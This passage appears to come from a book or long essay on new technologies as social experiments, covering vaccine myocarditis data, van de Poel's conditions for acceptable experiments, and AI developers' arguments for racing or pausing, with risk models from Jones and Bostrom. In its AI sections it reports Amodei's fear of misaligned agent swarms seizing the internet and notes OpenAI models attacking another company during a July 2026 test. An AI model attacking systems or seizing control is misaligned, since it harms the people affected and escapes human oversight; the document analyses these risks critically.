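Matthew Oster and colleagues published the American figures in 2022. They checked reports of myocarditis among about 192 million people who had received an mRNA vaccine and confirmed 1,626 cases. The risk was greatest after the second dose, and the rates in the table count only cases that began within a week of that dose.

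| Age | Cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, males | The same, females |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 | 71 | 6 |
| 16 to 17 | 106 | 11 |
| 18 to 24 | 52 | 4 |

Among men over 50 the rate was below one per million. The American figures may be too low, since they depend on someone reporting each case. In Israel, where the ministry searched for cases more actively, Dror Mevorach and colleagues found a rate of about 1 in 6,600 among males aged 16 to 19 after the second dose. Most patients recovered quickly, though nearly all the younger patients in the American study went to hospital.

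The trial had almost no chance of finding this. At the average rate in Oster's data, about 0.2 cases would be expected among 21,720 vaccinated people. Even if all of them had been boys of 16 or 17, the expected number would have been only 2.3, with a 10% chance of seeing none. Pfizer would have had to vaccinate about 28,000 boys of that age to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case, and a single case would not have shown that the vaccine was the cause.

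Official advice changed as the evidence came in. In June 2021 the FDA added a warning about myocarditis to its information for patients and doctors. That autumn Sweden and Finland stopped giving young men the Moderna vaccine, which seemed to carry a higher risk than Pfizer's. In February 2022 American officials said that some people, especially males aged 12 to 39, might benefit from waiting eight weeks between doses. In 2025 the FDA required both companies to add more detailed myocarditis figures to their labels, including a rate of about 27 cases per million doses of a recent version of the vaccines in males aged 12 to 24.

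The trials' failure to detect myocarditis does not make the authorisation of December 2020 unjustified. More than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day, and a trial large enough to find a risk this small would have taken many more months. In June 2020 the FDA had written that trials might be too small to detect infrequent reactions, and it had required any application to include a plan for actively following vaccinated people. In hypothetical retrospection, officials could look back from a future in which the vaccines had caused myocarditis and still defend their decision. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 had also recommended continued checks, but the government let them lapse. In 2021 health officials did monitor vaccinated people, and they found the harm within months.

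The decision about adolescents is harder to defend in the same way. In May 2021 the FDA extended the authorisation to children aged 12 to 15 after a trial in which 1,131 children of that age received the vaccine. If a side effect did not appear in any of them, the same rule of thumb would only rule out rates above about 1 in 380. Children were also at much lower risk from Covid-19 than older adults, and Israel was already investigating the reports of myocarditis.

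British advisers considered the same age group that September, by which time they knew about myocarditis. They judged that the benefits of vaccination to healthy children slightly outweighed the harms, but not by enough to recommend vaccinating all of them. The country's four chief medical officers then recommended a single dose, mainly because outbreaks were keeping children out of school. The two groups had essentially the same medical evidence but disagreed about which benefits should count, and no trial could have settled that disagreement.

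### Why the designers' word was not enough

Some philosophers have held that a good designer can justify a new device before anyone uses it. Wybo Houkes, Pieter Vermaas and colleagues gave the example of a newly designed vaccine for an outbreak. In their view, the Dutch government and hospital staff could reasonably rely on the word of the scientists who developed it. Mebius (2022), in *Against ‘instantaneous’ expertise*, argues that they could not, because experts only have experience of past events, which don't include the new technology's effects in a patient's body.

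For Mebius, expertise supplies hypotheses about a technology, but only its performance in actual use can confirm them. Someone who knows how cheese and marmalade taste separately cannot deduce how they taste together. A chef might make a sensible guess, but somebody has to try the combination to find out. Similarly, Alfred Nobel knew both nitroglycerin and the chalky earth he mixed with it to make dynamite, but he had to test the mixture to learn that it was much safer to handle.

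One of his examples is Theranos, a company that claimed its machine could run many tests on a drop or two of blood. Experts and famous supporters vouched for the company, and by 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion. A 2016 study found that its test results fell outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as those of other laboratories, and the company closed in 2018. But Theranos is weak evidence for a claim about the limits of expertise, because its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was later convicted of defrauding investors, which is a simpler explanation for why her testimony was unreliable.

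Vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured bone in the spine to relieve pain, is a better example. Doctors reported remarkable results in the 1990s, the American public insurer Medicare began to pay for it in 2001, and surgeons were performing about 24,000 operations a year by 2004. In 2009 two trials found that it worked no better than a sham operation. The doctors were honest, and they had the experience of use in patients that Mebius asks for. Apparent success in practice is therefore not enough either, because without a comparison group these doctors could not tell how many of their patients would have felt better anyway.

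The race for a Covid-19 vaccine provided a cleaner test of his argument. The German company CureVac had worked on mRNA for twenty years, longer than BioNTech, and its vaccine also carried instructions for the spike protein. In a 2021 trial of about 40,000 people, its efficacy was 48%, although anyone judging by its similarity to Pfizer's vaccine would have expected it to do well. The virus had changed by then, which probably explains part of the difference from Pfizer's result, but the vaccine missed the 50% mark and CureVac withdrew it.

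Past experience can help predict how a new technology will affect health, and Mebius goes too far when he concludes that it never can. If he were right, nobody could justify giving the first volunteer a dose. The FDA let companies rely partly on safety data from similar vaccines when deciding whether to begin human trials, and this was sensible, because such data make some outcomes more likely than others. How strong the evidence must be depends on the next step. A well-supported guess can justify the first trials, which usually involve 10 to 100 healthy adults who have agreed to take part, but it could not have justified vaccinating a country.

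### When people cannot opt out

A vaccine trial works because each participant can agree to take part, most of the risk falls on that person, and a similar group can go unvaccinated for comparison. Few of the technologies considered so far have these features. A pedestrian cannot decline to share the road with an experimental self-driving car, and researchers cannot assign half a city to breathe leaded exhaust while the other half breathes clean air.

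Van de Poel distinguishes between individual and collective risks. Someone who worries about nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy a different brand, but the risk of a reactor meltdown falls on the whole neighbourhood. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who had described engineering as social experimentation since the 1980s, tried to preserve informed consent by proposing that a representative group could consent for everyone in a similar position. Van de Poel replies that they must specify how the group decides. If the decision must be unanimous, one member can block something that would benefit everyone else. If a majority is enough, those outvoted have not consented, and the arrangement is a kind of democratic approval.

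The right to leave an experiment is similarly hard to apply. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, studies technology tests in streets, shops and homes, including street lights meant to change the mood of people on a night out. Researchers often cannot identify who is taking part in such a test, so they cannot ask for consent or let people withdraw without changing the test drastically. For someone who lives in an experimental smart home, withdrawing might mean moving house. Mollen concludes that such research needs ethical rules and independent oversight, but that these cannot simply be copied from medicine.

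### Sixteen conditions

Van de Poel's own solution was to return to the principles behind informed consent. He examined three sets of rules for experiments on people: the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi doctors' trial, the World Medical Association's Helsinki Declaration, and the US government's "Common Rule". Almost every article in them served one of four aims: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. He then asked what each aim would require of a technology whose subjects nobody can list.

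| Aim | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Developers have already used the other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits |
| | 2. Somebody monitors the effects while protecting people's privacy |
| | 3. Those in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment |
| | 4. They contain the risks as far as they reasonably can |
| | 5. They scale up deliberately, so that mistakes stay small and people learn more |
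| | 6. They keep the arrangement flexible and avoid locking society in |
| | 7. The experiment does not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect some benefit to society |
| | 9. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping it |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people affected know about it |
| | 11. A democratically legitimate body has approved it |
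| | 12. The people affected can influence how it runs and whether it continues |
| | 13. They can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, or get extra protection or a particular benefit |
| | 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly |
| | 16. Harm is reversible, or those harmed receive compensation |

Van de Poel's eighth condition requires only that some benefit be likely. This is much weaker than the medical standard, which the FDA applied to the vaccines and which requires that a drug's expected benefits outweigh its risks. Van de Poel doesn't require that comparison because nobody has the figures to make it for a truly experimental technology. A product with a small benefit and a large unknown danger could therefore satisfy the eighth condition, so protection has to come from the other conditions, especially containment and gradual scaling.

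Biologists relied on both when they drew up rules for recombinant DNA, which splices genes from one organism into another. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying foreign genes, such as those from a tumour virus, could infect people, and leading researchers had already asked colleagues to hold off on the most worrying experiments. The meeting agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk. Ordinary laboratory precautions were enough for the safest work, while riskier work needed closed-off laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared infections did not appear. Nobody had to forecast how much harm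 an escaped bacterium would do. The rules did less well on democratic approval, since scientists had largely written them for themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined the issue.

### If almost nothing meets all sixteen

Few technologies, if any, seem to have met every condition. No legislature approved the iPhone, and people who dislike smartphones cannot opt out when banks and schools expect everyone to own one. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) asks whether some of the conditions are essential while others can give way to progress, and doubts that society will ever hold a new social networking app to them. Even the Covid-19 vaccines fell short, since by 2025 the American compensation scheme for people injured by them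 had received more than ten thousand claims and paid only a few dozen.

Van de Poel expected this objection. He treats each condition as a duty that holds unless stronger moral reasons outweigh it, and he presents the list as a framework for argument, not a checklist. This is realistic, but a developer can nearly always find a reason to set aside an inconvenient condition.

Two conditions should be much harder to set aside than the rest: someone must monitor the effects, and someone must be able and willing to stop. The argument for treating a launch as an experiment was that people can learn from it and correct their mistakes. If either condition is missing, the developer has just released the product and hoped it works out. The other conditions can partly make up for one another. Where people cannot withdraw, for instance, the case for public approval and compensation becomes stronger.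 How strict the requirements are should also depend on the stakes. A vote in parliament on every new app would protect people from very little, and established companies would probably use it to keep out competitors.

### Effects that exist only at scale

A more serious difficulty is that a small experiment can go perfectly and still reveal nothing about the effect that matters. Myocarditis did not pose this difficulty. It was rare, but it arose in individuals, at the same rate whether a thousand boys were vaccinated or a million, so vaccinating more people while keeping careful count was bound to reveal it eventually.

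Other effects appear only once many people use the technology. A navigation app that sends drivers down quiet side streets might save each of them five minutes in a trial with a hundred drivers. But if half the city used it, the side streets would be jammed and children could no longer play there. A randomised trial at that point could be just as misleading, because drivers with and without the app would be sitting in the same traffic, and the company might find no difference between them.

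Researchers can sometimes get around this by experimenting on whole communities. In early 2021, scientists in Serrana, a Brazilian town of about 45,000 people, offered a Chinese vaccine, CoronaVac, to nearly every adult, one group of neighbourhoods at a time. They reported that once about three-quarters of adults had been vaccinated, Covid-19 also declined among unvaccinated people. A trial that compared vaccinated individuals with their unvaccinated neighbours would have tended to miss that benefit, because both groups received it. A company could also test a navigation app or a new kind of phone in a whole town. But researchers cannot learn from one town how a technology will affect a national labour market, or how children will turn out after growing up with it.

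For effects like those, a developer can only scale up gradually and watch, as software companies, including some that make AI models, already do. This helps only if somebody has decided what to watch for and what result would stop the next step. The control dilemma gets worse with every step because more people come to depend on the product, so the time to choose a stopping point is before the first step. The FDA chose its 50% efficacy threshold before the large trials had any results. If a company waits until it has ten million users to decide how much harm is too much, it will have to decide when its investors and customers already have something to lose.

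## Artificial intelligence: the reasons its developers give in advance

The companies that build the most capable AI models also warn the public about them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is still developing more powerful ones. In January 2026 he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents, which pursue aims nobody gave them, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

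An AI company that has published a warning about a harm has foreseen it, so it can't plead ignorance the way the first makers of CFCs could. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) applies the standard of foreseeable harm to civilian AI that ends up being used in war, whatever its developers intended. The paper allows that developers may escape this responsibility by taking steps to make the harm less likely. AI companies go further and claim that building the technology is the right thing to do, arguing that people would die if it were delayed, that others would build it anyway, and that releasing it gradually lets society adapt.

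### Delay costs lives

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a disease kills a million people a year and its cure arrives a year late, a million people die who could have lived.

There is good reason to want a cure soon, but that justifies building a dangerous AI system only if the cure depends on that system, rather than on a narrower and safer one or on clinical trials that AI can't shorten much. Nobody can check a forecast of cures in advance, but people can check whether existing models have sped up drug development and how much of the remaining time goes on trials. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

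Even if the forecast is right, the benefits have to outweigh the chance of catastrophe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how large a chance that could be. In his main model, society gambles once. With probability δ, AI kills everyone immediately. Otherwise, people's consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. If U stands for the total wellbeing of everyone over time, with later years counting for less, the gamble is worth taking when

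(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Jones starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his middle case, a person whose consumption is c times today's average has a yearly wellbeing of 7 − 1/c. Wellbeing is therefore 6 at average consumption, and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7.

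In the model, each year counts for 2% less than the one before, half because of impatience and half because of the chance of dying, so a constant wellbeing of 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total. From this we subtract the shortfall, the amount by which people's wellbeing is below 7, which starts at 1 and shrinks as they get richer. The shortfall adds up to 1/0.04 = 25 without AI and 1/0.12, or about 8.3, with AI. The totals are then 325 and 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

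Jones repeated the calculation for people who value extra wealth more or less than this, and for AI that does more.

| What AI brings if nothing goes wrong | Extra wealth keeps much of its value | Middle case | Extra wealth soon means little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

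Longer lives affect the cutoff far more than greater wealth does. In the middle case, if AI halved the death rate but did not increase growth, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 26%. So Amodei is right to talk about disease more than about wealth.

But the 29% depends on Jones's unrealistic assumption that people have the same chance of dying at every age, so that halving that chance doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In reality, an adult's chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years. If AI lengthened life by a tenth, Jones's formula would put the acceptable risk at about 9%, and AI would have to slow ageing itself to justify a risk of one in four.

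Jones does not claim to have found the right level of risk. In a simpler version of the model, where the danger builds up as long as people use AI, the most risk-tolerant society should use it for 40 years if the risk is 1% a year, and not at all if it is 2%. He calls both figures "completely made up". He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse.

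### Now, later or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts much higher risks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

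(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's main assumption is that only people who already exist count. Someone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction. In Jones's model, if later years count almost as much as the present and AI does not lengthen life, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. Bostrom says in the preface to the version he posted online that a full answer would have to consider other important factors. A critic commenting on the post expected people to quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration anyway. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

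The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but developers can usually launch later instead. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who might wait for a better surgeon, and most of his paper is about how long to delay the launch.

The risk of dying while waiting is easy to estimate. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today. A one-year delay is worth it if that year's safety research lowers the risk to about 18%. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. His constant 2.5% is too high for the next few years because most people are not yet old. At the actual death rate, lowering the risk to about 19.4% is enough to justify the delay.

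Bostrom's results favour some delay in many cases. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he therefore recommends building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also finds that launching early if the system passes its safety tests and waiting if it fails works better than a fixed launch date, provided that the people in charge really would wait.

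Small technical errors can change such advice. In 2024 Houlden extended Jones's model to allow for pauses, and in August 2025 added a correction. A mistake in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on how carefully people build it. I think he is right, but this weakens the case for hurrying. He also believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If a two-year delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would save lives on average even at Bostrom's higher death rate. So the promise of cures is a good reason to build AI eventually, but a reason to build it quickly only if waiting would do little for safety.

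### Others would build it anyway

Amodei's other main reason is that if careful people don't build powerful AI, authoritarian governments may build it first. According to Semafor's summary of his January essay, he had argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that safe practices are possible and its rivals copy them.

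For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. There is also public evidence that rivals sometimes follow. After Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

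The argument works only if other developers would build the technology about as soon without the careful company, and if that company reduces the risks of AI by more than it adds to them by speeding up the race. Amodei admits a tension here, since a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the field.

An example with invented numbers shows how a careful company could lower or raise the risk of disaster by entering the race. Suppose that only the first powerful system matters, and that a careless company would build one with a 20% chance of disaster. A careful company, whose system would have a 10% chance, then enters the race. If each company is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 15%. But if the closer race makes both companies cut their testing, and this raises both risks by half, to 30% and 15%, the average becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the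 careful company had stayed out. With these numbers, entering lowers the average risk only if it raises both companies' risks by less than a third.

Nobody can measure these effects properly in advance, but outsiders can look for signs of them by counting the companies close to the frontier, checking whether testing times are shrinking, and seeing whether rivals adopt a safety practice after one company does. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress at the frontier. If so, either company could noticeably slow that progress by slowing its own work, and "others would build it anyway" is less true of them than of a company in tenth place.

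Organisations also abandon AI systems more often than the phrase suggests. Chappidi and Singh (2026) found in *To Build or Not to Build?* that they do so for many reasons besides ethics, including cost, poor data and legal risk. Those are mostly ordinary projects, not attempts at superintelligence, but a law that makes a dangerous project expensive might still stop a rival who would ignore an appeal to conscience.

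Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best practices Anthropic has in mind are badly inadequate. He also points out that Amodei himself admits a company can lead by example from second place, which seriously weakens the claim that a careful company has to be in front.

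Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record validates its overall strategy. The company has gone about six years without a catastrophe, but no other AI company has had one either, and the danger he describes comes from systems more capable than any Anthropic has built. The record can be used to judge whether Anthropic keeps its promises and whether rivals copy it, but it is very weak evidence of whether the next system will be safe.

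### When the most optimistic developer decides

Competition causes problems even if every developer is careful and nobody is greedy. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone.

Suppose ten developers have each built a similar model that is too dangerous to release. Each studies the evidence separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. The chance that a given developer gets it right is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

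1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

Suppose ten developers independently decide whether to release a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them releases the model, even though each can truthfully say that it is right nine times out of ten. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

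Developers who use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of the ten errs. If they all erred together, that chance would be 10%, the same as for a single developer, but then the agreement of the other nine would be no reassurance.

A developer who understands this should worry if it alone thinks a release is safe, because it may be the one that is mistaken. In the example, requiring one other developer to reach the same conclusion independently would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 65% to 26%. If six developers, a majority, had to agree, the chance would be about one in 7,000. Requiring everyone to agree would go too far, since one overcautious developer could then permanently block a safe and useful model.

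The belief that others would build it anyway makes the curse worse. A company has less reason to hold back a dangerous model if it expects someone else to release one soon. If all ten companies think this way, the first to release one by mistake leads the other nine to do the same.

### From a promise to pause to a plan for pacing

Anthropic's own policy shows the influence of this reasoning. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to its models' capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

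It makes sense for a single company to pause only if it has a significant lead, because the public may gain nothing if the company stops while an equally capable and less careful rival continues. But if every company adopted this rule, none would pause in a close race, even if all of them thought that pausing together would be best.

Companies in such a race can slow down only if they can trust one another to do the same, or if a government makes them. In a July 2026 letter, employees of AI companies sought to change the competition itself, and Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards doing so. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who can check daily whether it keeps its commitments. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He said this would need government help because some forms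 of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Promises alone have worked badly. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but nobody had set up a way to check.

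In November Amodei added detail, and Anthropic took some steps alone. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that this wait could grow. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace.

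These steps show that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. Investors did not seem to mind. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, shortly after the company had sold them to the public at $83. But six weeks is a short delay, and one morning's share price is weak evidence.

Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait, possibly 60 to 90 days. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law would also require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, let the government block models it judged unsafe, and set safety thresholds companies must meet before going further. Critics think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill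 to ban superintelligence permanently.

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Bostrom lists several ways one could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. These objections apply mostly to a pause that some developers evade or that ends badly, and less to a verified agreement. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, so the objections need the same scrutiny as the fears about AI.

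An agreement to slow AI development looks difficult for now. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government is also unlikely to join an agreement meant to keep it in second place, and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. There are some grounds for this suspicion, because Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China behind and supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes.

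Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Like the similar promises about leaded petrol and CFCs, this is worth little until someone specifies what evidence would be enough. The legal thresholds he wants could do that.

### Letting society adapt

OpenAI has made the best-known case for releasing AI step by step. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand each model, lets the company learn from actual use, and lets governments write rules for something they have seen. He added that OpenAI might change its approach if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the advantages.

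Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers about the real dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are a gold mine of insight. If he is right, some safety research was impossible until companies had built fairly capable systems.

The argument that companies should build more advanced models so that researchers can learn from them has no natural stopping point. Researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's, and more again the year after, so a company could always use the argument to justify one more step. It justifies building the next model only if people have had time to learn from the last one, and if what they learned could have led the company to stop.

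Gradual release gives people time to adapt only if the gaps between releases are longer than the time they need to notice a problem and deal with it. Suppose a company releases a slightly better model every four months, and schools take a year to discover that pupils using it have stopped learning to write. By then the company has released three more models, and schools haven't adapted to the first. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, which makes this condition harder to meet.

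This is the easiest of the developers' reasons to check, because a company can publish its waiting times and stopping points before each release, and anyone can see afterwards whether it kept to them. Amodei's 14-day wait is a start and may be long enough to repeat some laboratory tests, but it is much too short to learn how a model affects the job market.

Spacing out public releases also doesn't limit how a company uses a model internally. A model that is improving its successor inside the company can be dangerous before any customer sees it, and the incident that alarmed Amodei most happened during OpenAI's own testing. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, replied to the September essay that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent some misuse, but society would then be adapting to models well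 behind the ones the companies had. When the public did see a new capability, it could be the sudden jump that gradual release is supposed to avoid.

### The people who have not agreed

Even if all these arguments succeeded, the companies would be risking other people's lives. Bostrom's comparison with surgery shows the problem, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and even an operation that doubles life expectancy is an assault if the patient refused it.

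One reply is that people accept the risk by using the products. But a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay has not agreed to the dangers of a later model she knows nothing about, and refusing to use chatbots would not protect her from them.

A better reply, drawn from Bostrom's argument, is that stopping also imposes something on people. A woman with an incurable cancer has not agreed to wait while researchers make AI safer. This is a fair point, and it means consent alone cannot settle the matter, since nobody can get everyone to agree to either course. But the two cases are not quite alike, because the disease would have killed her even if nobody had thought of AI, while a company that causes a catastrophe kills people who would otherwise have lived.

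People's interests also differ. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who is old or seriously ill should want superintelligence sooner than a healthy child should, because the child has time to wait for a safer version. Jones finds that poor people have more reason to accept the gamble than rich people, since extra consumption would do more for them. The executives who make the decisions are very rich, so by his reasoning they should be among the most cautious, unless they mind risk much less than other people or expect a larger share of the gains.

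If individual consent is impossible, public approval has to take its place. Amodei accepts that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and gives this as one reason to slow down. But an American election can't represent everyone exposed to the risk, because about 96% of them live in other countries. Bostrom replied to critics of his paper that voters and governments care relatively little about foreigners or about people who may live thousands of years from now. This accurately describes how governments decide, but it does not give them permission to put those people at risk.

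Surveys from 2025, before the incidents that alarmed Amodei, suggest that most Americans would not approve of the present race. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but the other two surveys also found more caution than enthusiasm.

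None of these questions covered what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for a cure for cancer or a much longer life. Many of those who want proof of safety might accept a small risk if told what they stood to gain, and others might refuse even a tiny one. Jones and Bostrom had to assume how people would weigh that trade-off. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that would put the question to the public directly. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Developers could hardly win that support without first telling people how large they think the risk is.

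## Artificial intelligence: what pre-release analysis found and what it missed

Developers can tell the public how large a risk is only if they can estimate it before release. Since 2019, OpenAI has tried holding a model back while watching how people used smaller versions, recruiting forecasters, bringing in outside testers and, most recently, simulating a launch. These methods produced useful findings, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test, before there was a release to decide on.

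### GPT-2: one model in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first and released the others over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, explains that the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

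In August, when the second-largest version was already out, OpenAI said it expected to release the largest in a few months, but that malicious use or a partner's findings could change this. It did not say how much misuse would be enough to change the plan.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The third-largest version scored 6.07 out of 10, the second-largest 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version, since anyone who wanted to deceive people could already use a model that was nearly as good. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but a developer could use it to justify any number of small increases that together add up to a large one.

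OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 written by machines and 495 written by people. About five in six flagged articles would therefore be human-written.

The most important finding was that OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is limited evidence, because a government propaganda unit does not discuss its methods where an AI company can read about them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent.

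That forecast has proved accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is. In 2019 OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect, but probably wrong to expect much of it from GPT-2. Its caution was still defensible, because the delay only kept the public from using a modestly useful text generator for a few months.

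Staged release works only while the developer controls the model. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Substantial research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

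### GPT-4: forecasters and an unfinished test

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It did so partly because it feared the release would set off a race in which developers lowered their safety standards.

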